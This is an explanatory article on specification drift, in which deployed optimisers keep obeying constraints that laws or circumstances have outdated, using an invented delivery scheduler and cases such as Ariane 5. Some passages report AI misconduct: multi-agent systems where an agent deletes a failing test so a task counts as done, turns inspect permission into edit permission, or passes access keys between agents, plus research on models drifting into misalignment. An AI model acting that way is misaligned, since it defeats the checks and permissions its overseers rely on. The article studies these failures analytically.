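# Detecting specification drift in deployed optimisation systems

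## What is specification drift?

Specification drift is the growing gap between a system's once-adequate specification and what the law, a policy or the people affected now require. The systems concerned are optimisers, which are programs that look for the best available decision within limits that someone wrote down or that the program learned in training. An optimiser with an out-of-date specification may have no bugs and always do exactly what its designers specified.

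Suppose a delivery company uses a scheduler to fill its drivers' shifts. Each night the scheduler looks for the cheapest plan that gets the parcels delivered. It cannot plan a shift longer than ten hours, because that is the legal limit. Then parliament lowers the limit to nine, and nobody at the company edits the scheduler. The next night it still plans ten-hour shifts, its built-in check passes all of them, and the company is breaking the law.

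The total cost is the scheduler's *objective*, the quantity it minimises. The ten-hour limit is a *constraint*, a condition every plan must meet no matter how much money a longer shift would save. The objective and constraints together make up the *specification*, the statement of what the system must do. The scheduler's specification is a few lines of code, but in a system trained on examples it may exist only as a pattern learned in training, which is harder to read and amend.

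The working-time law is a *norm*, something that a law, a policy or a community currently requires or forbids. A *requirement* is the state of the world that the people responsible want the system to bring about or protect, in this case that drivers stop work after ten hours at most. The specification also contains the number ten, but it applies to plans rather than drivers. The scheduler controls the numbers in a plan but not when a driver goes home. A *domain assumption* is a belief about the world that must be true for obeying the specification to meet the requirement. Here, the company assumes that drivers work the hours in the plan and no more.

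### The formula and its two failures

These distinctions come from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) explains them using a zoo turnstile. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments, but the controlling software cannot detect entries. It receives a signal when a coin drops or a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can send a signal to lock or unlock the barrier. Its specification therefore covers only locking and unlocking. Meeting the requirement also depends on facts about the turnstile: nobody can enter without pushing, the next visitor cannot push until the last one has gone through, and the lock stops the barrier from moving. If the barrier wore loose enough for two people to squeeze through on one push, the software would still meet its specification,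 but people could enter without paying.

Zave and Jackson gave the general form two years later, in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave has since summarised its message as saying that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing" that matters. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the paper's conditions for calling the work finished. The engineers must have checked with the customer that the requirements express everything the customer wants, and checked that their own domain knowledge is true of the environment. They must also have proved that the domain knowledge and the specification together entail the requirements, and that the two do not contradict each other. The second proof matters because in classical logic a contradiction entails anything, so a specification that contradicted the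 domain knowledge would "satisfy" every requirement.

The 1997 paper used the letter K for domain knowledge. Ernst, Borgida and colleagues, in *An Overview of Requirements Evolution*, use W, for the world, which gives

W, S ⊢ R

where S is the specification, R the requirement, and ⊢ means "entail". For the scheduler, let *p* be the hours that the plan gives a driver and *h* the hours that the driver actually works:

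- S: *p* ≤ 10
- W: *h* ≤ *p*
- R: *h* ≤ 10

From S and W it follows that *h* ≤ *p* ≤ 10, which is R.

If the company moves to a new warehouse where drivers queue for up to an hour to load their vans before the planned shift begins, W becomes W′, which is *h* ≤ *p* + 1. The scheduler still keeps *p* at ten or below, but this guarantees only *h* ≤ 11, so W′ and S do not entail R, even though the law has not changed. If the warehouse stays the same but parliament changes the law so that R becomes R′, which is *h* ≤ 9, W and S do not entail R′ because they still guarantee only *h* ≤ 10.

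Either way, every plan satisfies S, so an auditor who compared the plans with the specification would find nothing wrong. If only one of these failures has occurred, lowering the limit in the code to nine hours fixes it. If both have occurred, the limit must be eight. If the company set it to nine in response to the new law, some drivers would still work ten hours because of the queue at the warehouse.

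The original proof that W and S entail R remains valid after launch, but W may no longer describe the actual drivers, or R the actual duty. Zave and Jackson's conditions mark the end of a design project, and people checked R and W only informally, on a particular date. This is a reason to monitor requirements, and *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (Chopra, 2012) supports monitoring because domain assumptions may change after deployment.

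Ernst and colleagues treat any change in W or R as a reason to check again whether the specification suffices. Their example is a payment system for football stadiums, which has to comply with the card industry's data security standard. The system uses a particular make of card terminal. A new requirement is then added to protect card numbers with a secure hash (a scrambled form that nobody can practically reverse). The stadium has to replace the terminals because they do not support the hash, even though they work as well as before.

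In that example, the stadium's top-level requirement to comply with the standard stays the same, and the demand for hashing appears beneath it. The scheduler's requirement could be structured the same way. If the company had written "no driver works longer than the legal limit", the new law would leave R unchanged but falsify the domain assumption that the legal limit is ten hours. Whether a change in the law belongs under R or under W therefore depends partly on how the requirement is worded. Ernst and colleagues similarly suspect that requirements that seem to last for ever do so because they are abstract. Abstract wording does not remove the problem, since the code still needs a number and somebody still has to notice that the number is wrong.

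### Data drift and concept drift

In machine learning, "drift" usually has a statistical meaning. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard division. In *covariate shift*, which many engineers call *data drift*, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes while P(*y* | *x*), the probability of each correct output *y* given the input *x*, stays the same. For example, when a car detector trained only on sunny days is used in snow, the images change but what counts as a car does not. In *concept drift* proper, P(*y* | *x*) itself changes, so the same input now calls for a different output. The terms are used loosely, and *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) notes that some authors use "concept drift" even when only the inputs change.

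The delivery company experiences data drift every December, when the number of parcels goes up. This increase alone changes neither the legal limit nor the link between planned and worked hours. Concept drift can do more damage. Suppose the scheduler relies on a model that predicts driving times, and the city lowers its speed limits. Routes now take longer than predicted and drivers finish later than planned, so the domain assumption *h* ≤ *p* no longer holds. Concept drift in one component has caused specification drift in the whole system.

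The two overlap more directly when a rule defines the correct answer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) defines concept drift as a change in the relationship between inputs and *desired* outputs, and a new law can change the desired outputs overnight. Suppose the company also has a classifier that marks past work shifts as lawful or unlawful. After the reform, the correct label for a shift of nine and a half hours is different, although the shift itself is the same. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, calls this "rule-induced concept shift". If Q is the old rule and Q′ the new one, the affected records are exactly those *z* for which Q(*z*) ≠ Q′(*z*). When a fraud rule's threshold drops from 5,000 to 3,000, only transactions between those amounts can change label. In the work-shift example,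 only shifts longer than nine hours and no longer than ten change label.

By the formula, this is concept drift, because P(*y* | *x*) has changed. It is also specification drift, because the classifier still follows a rule that used to be right. The two differ in where the evidence appears. Lamaakal observes that conventional methods infer concept drift from incoming data and prediction errors. But if the clerks who label the shifts keep using ten hours, the recorded labels do not change and the classifier appears to make no errors. Even when the data do change, quite different causes can produce changes that look the same in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, as Barboza and colleagues warn.

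The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng kept the categories apart for a related reason. His July 2021 letter *Developing AI Products Part 5* describes a system that flags construction workers who spend more than five seconds in a dangerous area without a hard hat. Safety requirements then change, and the threshold becomes three seconds. Ng grants that such a case sometimes shows up as concept drift, but he lists it separately as "changing requirements" because the source is often a change in the product specification rather than in the world. His category fits a team that knows about the new threshold and updates its product. Specification drift covers the time before the update, including any time when nobody on the team has heard of the change.

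### When the specification was never right, or the system stops following it

In specification gaming, a system also satisfies its specification but produces results its owners don't want. It differs from drift because the system exploits a loophole that existed when someone wrote the specification. For example, a scheduler might split a twelve-hour day into two six-hour shifts, five minutes apart, so that each is under the limit. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the same plan would have been acceptable at launch. The ten-hour shift would have been acceptable then, but the split day would not.

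A model can also change while the norm stays the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that keeps learning from its users. People who push back against a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually refuses less, and after six months the original safety evaluation no longer describes its behaviour. According to the article, an evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next update. The evaluation does still describe the model's behaviour until then, but its verdict can become outdated sooner if the standard behind it changes.

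Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider the stronger claim that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers keep selecting for the appearance of alignment with fixed, unreliable tests. They call this the Alignment Drift Hypothesis and think it is probably false of current language-model agents. In their small experiment, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters hardly drifted under further training, while misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell again, which does not fit the hypothesis either. The hypothesis is about models moving away from a specification, whereas specification drift can do harm even when the model does not change.

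The term closest in name to specification drift is *constraint drift*, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. They study teams of language-model agents that delegate work to one another, keep summaries in memory and call outside tools. In their main example, a user asks for a fix to a login bug without exposing access keys, touching the production configuration or deleting tests. These rules are present at the start but lose their force along the way. They say a constraint has force when it is available at the moment of action, tied to the authority under which the agent acts, checkable against the action's effects, and possible to reconstruct afterwards.

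They distinguish five ways of losing it, which can overlap:

- Memory drift: a ban on deleting anything outside the login module becomes, in a summary, an instruction to clean up irrelevant files.
- Authority drift: permission to inspect a file turns into permission to edit it.
- Information-flow drift: an access key travels in a message between agents.
- Accountability drift: the log records a deletion but no evidence that anyone authorised it.
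- Utility-induced drift: an agent deletes a failing test so that the task counts as done.

Because the final answer may look compliant in every one of these cases, Li and colleagues want checks on the whole process. They propose turning each rule into a digitally signed record with a scope, a version number and an expiry date, and having software test every critical action against the current records. This addresses a system that departs from a sound constraint, but it would also preserve the delivery company's ten-hour limit through every hand-off, long after the law had changed, unless somebody issued a new version. The expiry date might at least prompt someone to check whether the limit still applied.

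### An unsettled term

Some writers use "drift" for a mismatch between a specification and the software that is supposed to implement it. This usage is common in work on spec-driven development, in which programmers direct AI coding tools from a written specification. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes "silent drift", in which developers change the code, put off updating the specification, and never return to it, while the tests keep passing. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes the same problem in older design documents, which fall behind until people trust only the code. Programmers interviewed for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) reported that the two diverged either because the coding agent departed from the specification or because later changes to the code left the specification out of date.

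*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "specification drift" for an incident during a software migration. The specification listed six AI personas. After the move to a new development environment, three of them were missing and three unspecified ones were running in their place. An AI assistant in that environment had apparently invented the replacements.

In all of these cases, making the software and the document agree again would end the drift, but this would not help the delivery company, whose scheduler already matches its specification.

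## How does a correct constraint become outdated?

The delivery company's ten-hour limit can become outdated in at least five ways. The most obvious is a change in the law, but in most of the others nobody rewrites a rule. The limit was correct at launch because the domain assumptions W and the specification S together entailed the requirement R. That entailment can fail because R has changed, because W is no longer true, or because the words and variables in S no longer refer to what they used to. The company needs to know which of these has happened because each needs a different repair.

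### An authority changes the rule

When parliament lowers the limit from ten hours to nine, R changes while W and S stay as they were. If parliament had raised the limit to eleven instead, the old guarantee would still hold, because a driver who works at most ten hours also works at most eleven. The company would lose some money by planning shorter shifts than it could, but it would not break the law.

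A reform can also introduce a different kind of rule. Suppose the daily limit stays at ten hours and parliament adds a weekly limit of 48. Five ten-hour shifts come to 50 hours, so a driver's week can be unlawful although every day in it is lawful. The engineers need to add a constraint on the week's total, *p*₁ + … + *p*₇ ≤ 48, because lowering the daily limit would be a clumsy fix. They also need a record of what each driver has worked since Monday, which the scheduler lacks because it solves each night's schedule as a separate problem. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) warn that modellers often assume the decisions in a sequence are independent when they are not.

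The ten-hour limit was correct when the engineers set it. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that people should judge an AI system against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time and not by how it turned out. By that standard, the engineers did their job. But the scheduler makes new plans every night, and a plan made after the reform is a new act under a law that anyone at the company could have looked up.

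### The world changes and the same rule protects less

Suppose instead that the law stays at ten hours and the summers get hotter. Parliament chose ten hours to keep drivers from dangerous exhaustion, based on an assumption about how tiring an hour's work is. As an invented example, say an hour adds one unit of strain on a mild day and a driver is in danger above ten units. A ten-hour shift is then only just safe. If an hour in a heatwave adds 1.25 units, a ten-hour shift adds 12.5, and the longest safe shift is eight hours.

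Here W has failed. S is still sufficient if the company's requirement R is only that shifts be lawful, but not if R is that drivers get home safely. In mild summers a plan that met one requirement also met the other, so quite possibly nobody wrote the safety requirement down.

Optimisation models carry many assumptions of this kind in their parameters. Laufer and colleagues describe a logistics company that plans routes as if its trucks had constant fuel efficiency, so that it doesn't have to measure how consumption varies with speed, traffic lights or fuel grade. If a van has a ten-gallon tank and does 30 miles to the gallon, a constraint that keeps routes under 300 miles stops it from running out of fuel. Once the engine has aged and does only 27, the van runs out after 270 miles, so it can fail to finish a route that satisfies the constraint.

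Sometimes no review at launch could have found the weak assumption, because the fact that falsifies it did not exist yet. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company optimise an interaction between proteins, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and someone who wanted to do harm could now use the same help.

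### A term changes meaning

The company's drivers do a morning round and an afternoon round, and in between they wait at the depot for the afternoon's parcels. The statute limits "working time" to ten hours, and everyone has taken that to mean loading, driving and delivering. Then a court rules that the waiting counts too, because the drivers cannot leave. A driver who spends eight and a half hours on the rounds and two hours waiting now counts as having worked ten and a half hours, although neither the wording of the statute nor the driver's day has changed.

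The scheduler adds up loading, driving and delivering time and stores the total as "working time". R now covers more hours, but the arithmetic in S is unchanged. The words in S have changed in meaning, however, because a manager who reads "working time ≤ 10" in the documentation after the ruling will assume that it includes the wait, which the scheduler still leaves out. The mismatch is harder to find when the specification is a sentence in a language model's instructions, because there is no sum to inspect and the model applies whatever sense of "working time" it learned in training.

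*Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* starts from the question of whether new technology alters a concept, such as being alive, or only the way people apply it. Its answer is that disruption comes from changes in the inferences that connect a network of concepts, whether or not any single concept has changed. By the same reasoning, the company does not need to settle whether the court discovered what "work" had always meant or gave it a new meaning. Either way, there is a new inference from "the driver was waiting at the depot" to "those hours count towards the limit", and the scheduler's arithmetic leaves it out.

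Such changes may not cause visible confusion. In *What is conceptual disruption?*, Marchiori and Scharp (2024) define conceptual disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of concepts, and they reject accounts that explain it as uncertainty about how to apply them. For example, the company's planners might have no doubt about how to count a driver's hours and still count them wrongly.

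### The system's own operation changes behaviour around it

A prediction is *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which change where people drive. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field that grew out of this idea, describes the effect with a map D. For a model with parameters θ, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears after deployment, so deploying a different model would have led to different data.

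Suppose the scheduler predicts that each delivery stop takes *m* minutes and plans the rounds accordingly. Drivers hurry when they get less time, so a stop takes 2 + *m*/2 minutes. Every month the company retrains the model on the recorded times. The first model predicts six minutes and the drivers take five. The next predicts five and they take four and a half. The times approach four minutes, where the prediction is exactly right and retraining changes nothing, because 2 + 4/2 = 4. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the usual name for this condition, *performative stability*, meaning that the model looks optimal on the data it generates. Formally, the stable parameters θₛ minimise the expected loss E[ℓ(*z*; θ)] when the data *z* come from D(θₛ).

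Now suppose the drivers got from six minutes down to four by skipping their rest breaks. One of the company's domain assumptions was that drivers take the breaks in the plan, and the scheduler's own plans have made it false. Over the same months, the prediction error fell from one minute to zero. *Performative Prediction* presents retraining as "a natural equilibrating dynamic rather than a nuisance", which is fair with regard to accuracy, but an equilibrium can still be bad for the people affected. A stricter standard, *performative optimality*, requires the lowest loss that any model could achieve on the data its own use produces. Meeting that standard would not help the drivers either, as long as the loss measures only prediction error.

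Feedback of this kind can also be hard to see in the records. Laufer and colleagues discuss predictive policing software that sent officers to neighbourhoods where police had previously recorded crime. Studies that modelled such decisions in sequence found that the decisions could produce runaway feedback, even though each one looked optimal on its own.

In all these cases the system's operation falsifies W. Over a longer time it might alter R too. Großmann uses the term *performative target shift* for the possibility that an AI system influences the preferences and values by which people later judge it. At the delivery company, drivers and managers might after a few years regard a day without breaks as normal. The specification would then match the prevailing norm, but a drivers' union would probably not consider the problem fixed.

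### The system moves, or can do more

The company buys a rival abroad and installs its scheduler there. The limit in that country is nine hours, and the roads are steep and slow, so drivers finish later than planned. Both R and W now differ from what the engineers had in mind, although no law or road has changed. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview, the host asks whether this kind of move, to a slightly different place, belongs with learning something new about how the world works. Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answers that the same formalism covers both, from the smallest shift to a complete change in the categories that a system uses.

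When a system has learned its specification from examples, its dependence on the original setting may not be visible until the setting changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) cites CoinRun, a platform game in which agents earn a reward for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. In the training levels, going right and getting the coin had required the same behaviour.

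New abilities can make a constraint outdated, just as a new place can. Suppose the company lets the scheduler message drivers and reassign parcels during the day. The nightly plan still keeps every shift to ten hours, but at four in the afternoon the scheduler sends six more parcels to a driver whose planned shift is nearly over. The assumption in W that drivers work no longer than planned (*h* ≤ *p*) was true partly because nothing in the system could lengthen a shift once the plan was out. The new ability makes that assumption false, and the constraint in S doesn't cover the afternoon message because it applies only to the nightly plan.

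An upgrade can even leave a constraint with nothing to apply to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to the entities in its model of the world, its *ontology*. If the agent replaces that ontology, the old goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to resolve this before it can plan towards the goal. The scheduler could be worse off, because it might carry on planning without resolving the problem. Suppose a new version drops shifts and assigns parcels one at a time to the nearest driver. The rule "every shift lasts at most ten hours" is now true of every plan, because no plan contains any shifts. The check would pass even if a driver worked for fourteen hours. S has lost its meaning, even though its text, the law and the drivers have not changed.

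### The specification trap

A careful company could repair each of these failures once it knew about them. In *Exploring Syntropic Frameworks in AI Alignment*, Spizzirri (2025) doubts that such repairs can be enough for highly autonomous AI systems. Spizzirri calls the argument "the specification trap", which became the paper's title when it was revised in 2026. It is aimed at any method that directs a system towards a fixed formal statement of human values, such as a reward function, a list of written principles or a learned model of people's preferences. The argument combines three philosophical problems.

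The *is-ought gap* is David Hume's observation that facts alone do not entail conclusions about what anyone should do. If the delivery company trained its scheduler on ten years of managers' decisions, the records might show that managers approved eleven-hour shifts every December, but not whether they should have.

*Value pluralism*, which Spizzirri takes from Isaiah Berlin, is the view that human values are many, that they conflict, and that they cannot all be ranked on a common scale. Spizzirri applies it to Constitutional AI, a training method in which written principles guide the feedback to a model. A constitution that requires both helpfulness and harmlessness does not specify how to handle a request that is both useful and dangerous. The model's response depends on a weighting learned in training, which nobody wrote down or defended.

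The third problem bears most directly on drift. The original *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is how to describe an action in logic without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Spizzirri's *extended frame problem* is that any encoding of values will be a poor fit for the situations that advanced AI later creates, because people made the encoding with concepts that predate those situations. Taking "transparency" and "consent" as examples, Spizzirri argues that AI systems, as they operate, create new ethical categories such as "synthetic transparency" and "manipulated consent", which a fixed set of principles does not cover.

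Suppose, for example, that a rule requires a bank to explain every loan refusal. A language model can satisfy the rule with a clear, courteous letter that has nothing to do with how the bank reached its decision. Suppose another rule requires the bank to get customers' consent before it shares their data. A system that has learned which wording works on each customer will get them to click "agree" almost every time.

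Spizzirri grants that each problem has partial workarounds, but locates the trap in how one workaround undermines another. The criticisms of particular training methods suggest how this could happen. Developers who do not want to infer values from behaviour can write down principles, but the principles conflict. To avoid fixing the trade-offs in advance, they can use *assistance games*, in which the AI treats a person's goal as unknown and learns about it through interaction. This assumes that the person has one consistent ranking of outcomes, which Berlin denied. The evidence for the ranking is also behaviour, which brings back Hume's gap. If the AI then changes the environment, the developers need new evidence, which is more behaviour that the AI has helped produce.

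This is a persuasive demonstration that no workaround is complete, but it does not establish that the workarounds fail in combination. A team could take some norms from written principles and others from observed preferences, revise both, and be left with tolerable errors that shrink over time. In an earlier version of the paper, Spizzirri claimed that the argument proves fixed values cannot produce robust alignment, but the revision softens this to a description of structural vulnerabilities and calls its main prediction an empirical wager.

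Many norms also reach a system through institutions such as parliament, which avoids much of the difficulty. Großmann, who divides the problem of specifying values into similar normative, epistemic and dynamic parts, discusses a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. It does, though societies already live with imperfect answers to that problem. The delivery company takes its limit from parliament, so it does not have to infer the limit from what managers usually do or work out how to weigh a driver's rest against a late parcel. The company still faces the extended frame problem, because the limit was written for circumstances that may not last.

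The revised argument says that the trouble begins at *closure*, the point where a specification stops updating from the process it governs. Spizzirri separates four kinds:

- Parameter closure: the model's weights no longer change after training.
- Objective closure: the quantity that the system optimises is fixed.
- Oversight closure: people stop correcting the system, or do so only as a formality.
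- Conceptual closure: the system cannot revise the categories through which it interprets values.

A system counts as closed if it has both objective and conceptual closure, even if its weights keep changing. This definition makes the claim testable in principle. The claim would be false if a closed system stayed aligned while its abilities and autonomy grew and its surroundings changed.

### Is a change of meaning just concept drift?

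A machine-learning engineer might reply that little of this is new. The court's ruling on waiting time changes P(*y* | *x*), so it is a case of concept drift, which *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls "real drift". A day with eight and a half hours on the rounds and two at the depot used to be labelled "lawful" and is now labelled "unlawful". The system itself may have caused the change in Spizzirri's cases, but *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* already covers this under the name *performative concept drift*. The field also has a term for some changes that do not originate in the data. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) distinguishes *criterion drift*, which results from the algorithm's choices, from real concept drift, while accepting that the expected behaviour changes in both cases.

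The reply works as long as *x* contains everything that the new meaning depends on. Suppose the company's shift classifier receives only the hours that drivers spent on their rounds, and that in 40 per cent of the shifts with eight and a half such hours, the driver waited for more than an hour and a half. After the ruling, the probability that a shift with this input is unlawful rises from 0 to 0.4. A drift detector could detect the rise if it had correct labels. But retraining cannot fix the problem, because any single answer the classifier gives for this input will be wrong at least 40 per cent of the time. Somebody has to work out that the data should include waiting time and add a column for it. A change of meaning can therefore fit the formula for concept drift and still not be fixable in the usual way, by fitting a new function to the same inputs.

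Another way to shrink Spizzirri's problem is to say that the meaning of "transparency" never changed. Franklin and colleagues point out that nearly all human concepts refer to bundles of features that tend to occur together. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain went along with it. Surgeons can now stop a heart without causing either, so a police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues call this separation of features *model splintering*.

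"Transparency" looks like the same kind of case. An explanation from the bank was a good *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, for the customer's ability to check the decision, as long as its writer had some connection with the decision. Fluent text from a language model breaks that connection. The people who wanted banks to explain themselves still want the same thing, so R is unchanged and a domain assumption in W has become false. On this reading, the extended frame problem would often be the failure that Jackson and Zave described with their turnstile, except that the software itself has made the domain assumption false.

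Some cases can't be resolved by correcting an assumption about the world. *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance* (Halsband, 2025) considers patients on ventilators who had lost brain-stem activity and could not breathe unaided. They were "dead" by the criteria of breathing and brain activity but "alive" by the criterion of the heart. Doctors could not tell what to do from the facts alone, because the old concept of death supported two answers and people had to choose between them. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that a concept sometimes has one clear extension to a new situation and sometimes has several possible ones.

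One rough way to tell them apart is to show the new case to the people responsible for the rule. If they agree on how to judge it, R was clear all along and the engineers can repair W or S. If they disagree, R is unsettled until someone with the authority decides. They would probably agree about the bank's invented explanations, since few people who asked for reasons would accept fake ones. The tailored request for consent is harder to judge, because salespeople have always adjusted their pitch to the customer and there is no obvious point at which this becomes manipulation. Of Spizzirri's two examples, "consent" is therefore better evidence of a problem that goes beyond false assumptions.

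### Would more frequent updates solve the problem?

If trouble begins when a specification stops being updated, the natural solution is to update it more often. Suppose the law is equally likely to change on any day, and the company checks it and revises its scheduler every *T* days. Unlawful plans then continue for *T*/2 days on average and *T* days at most. The average is about two weeks for monthly revisions and half a day for nightly ones. Franklin and colleagues consider continual learning (retraining on new data during deployment) essential for keeping concepts up to date.

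*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer could argue that a system is safe, and it relies on the same idea. To support the claim that the system's error rate will stay below a threshold during deployment, it proposes continuing to train the system throughout deployment, with updates frequent enough to prevent significant deviations. According to the sketch, this does not work in high-stakes settings, where even a few errors can cause great harm before training corrects them.

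Spizzirri considers more frequent retraining as a solution and rejects it. Retraining every hour instead of every month makes a specification less stale, but the system still optimises a fixed target between updates. With an *open* specification, the system would instead revise its values continuously, through its dealings with people and the consequences of its actions.

As a point about timing, this is unconvincing. A statute is also fixed between amendments, and it protects drivers well enough if the amendments arrive in time. Computers revise their contents in discrete steps, so "continuously" can only mean "at very short intervals". The risk depends on how much harm can happen within one interval. For a scheduler updated nightly, that may be one overlong shift per driver. For a system that can do something irreversible in a second, no realistic interval is short enough, and the safety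 case sketch reaches that conclusion without any theory of snapshots.

The reply is stronger as a point about what an update can change. Spizzirri is right that an update confined to the old objective and the old categories does not correct errors in either. If the clerks who label shifts still use ten hours, hourly retraining reproduces the old rule. If the data have no column for waiting, the model cannot account for waiting, however often it is retrained. In the delivery-stop example, monthly retraining itself removed the drivers' breaks, and weekly retraining would have removed them sooner.

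But engineers can change the objective and the categories. They can read the court's ruling, add a column and write a new constraint. Spizzirri's definition of openness excludes this, because it requires that a system be able to revise its concepts without external retraining. It is not obvious, though, why the revision has to happen inside the machine. A closed scheduler and an attentive legal department together form a system that is open in every way that matters to the drivers. To show that this arrangement must fail, one would have to show that AI systems will create new situations faster than people can understand and respond to them. That may be true of very capable autonomous agents, but it is a claim about speed and staffing that does not follow from Hume or Berlin.

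Spizzirri acknowledges that open specifications also have dangers. A system's values might diverge from people's in ways that are hard to detect, or somebody might manipulate the process that forms them. Anyone who monitors the process needs a specification of what to look for, and that specification could itself become closed. Spizzirri also concedes that there is some force to the objection that "open specification" is a placeholder for a solution. With a legal norm, the worry is more practical, because a scheduler free to revise its concept of "working time" through daily contact with dispatchers under pressure might well revise it in the dispatchers' favour.

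For a delivery company, Spizzirri and the critics differ little in practice. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are adequate for tools, provided that the specification is correct and people monitor and contain the system. Sarma (2026) goes further in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, arguing that optimisation-based systems, including language models trained on human feedback, can follow rules but can never be governed by norms, because norms apply to situations that no finite list of rules anticipates. But this argument also leads to the advice to treat the system as an instrument and leave normative judgment to people.

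Spizzirri regards tools and autonomous systems as different in kind. The scheduler that learned to message drivers, and then to reassign their parcels, suggests that a company could move from one to the other in small steps without ever deciding to. Even while the system is still a tool, a specification that was correct at launch can become outdated. For the ten-hour limit to remain adequate, somebody has to monitor the courts, the weather and the drivers' breaks as well as the plans.

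## What has specification drift looked like in deployed systems?

The delivery company is an invented example, so it fits the definition of specification drift more neatly than real cases do. The hard part is usually deciding whether the specification was ever adequate, because one that was wrong from the start has not drifted. Four real cases have good public records: a rocket, a kidney waiting list, a program that recommends rents, and a chatbot.

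### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5, a European rocket, first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), an independent inquiry board traced the accident to software that Ariane 5 had inherited from its predecessor, Ariane 4.

The software was part of the inertial reference system, which works out the rocket's attitude and movement from onboard sensors. One function, which aligned the sensors before lift-off, calculated a "horizontal bias" that depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value exceeded that limit. BTW Media explains that the conversion raised an error, and the specified response was to shut the unit down. The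 backup unit was identical, so the two failed about one data cycle apart and the rocket lost its guidance.

In the notation used for the scheduler:

- S: convert the horizontal bias to 16 bits without checking its size
- W: the horizontal bias stays within the 16-bit range while the function runs
- R: the rocket always has correct attitude data

W was true of Ariane 4. Ariane 5 reached much higher horizontal speeds early in its flight, so W became false while S and R stayed the same. The programmers had protected comparable conversions against this error, but left this one unprotected because they reasoned that the value was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The function's results meant nothing after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement that did not apply to Ariane 5.

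Nobody noticed the mismatch between Ariane 5's old inertial software and its new trajectory before the rocket exploded. The engineers had left the trajectory out of the inertial system's specification. They also tested the complete control loop with simulated outputs in place of the real inertial units, so they never ran the old software on the new trajectory before the flight. Investigators later reproduced the failure in simulation, which suggests that a suitable test would have found it. Lions recommended switching the alignment function off at lift-off and testing the whole system with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible.

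The case is a precedent for specification drift rather than a full example, because an inertial reference system does not optimise anything and no norm changed. The failure followed one of the routes already described, in which a system moves to a new setting. The engineers reused the software because it had worked in an earlier rocket, where the assumption behind it was true and the conversion was harmless. This makes the case a precedent, although a strict reader could object that the specification for Ariane 5 was a new document and was wrong from the day someone approved it. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the accident as a case study in system engineering, which fits the reading given here.

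### The kidney waiting list

The United States keeps a national waiting list for donated kidneys, and patients whose waiting time starts earlier generally get a kidney sooner. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules. An adult's waiting time starts with regular dialysis or, if the patient has registered for a transplant, with a *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR) of 20 millilitres per minute or less, according to *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022), a briefing for the OPTN's board. GFR is the rate at which the kidneys filter the blood, and the normal rate for most adults is above 90.

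Measuring GFR directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories usually estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used 1999 equation multiplied the estimate by about 1.2 for Black patients, and its 2009 successor multiplied it by 1.159. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) reports that the developers of the 1999 equation found more creatinine in the blood of Black participants than in that of white participants with the same measured GFR. To support the adjustment, they cited studies which reported that Black people had more muscle on average. Those studies had serious flaws, including poorly selected samples, and the staff who recorded participants' ethnicity had probably judged it by skin colour.

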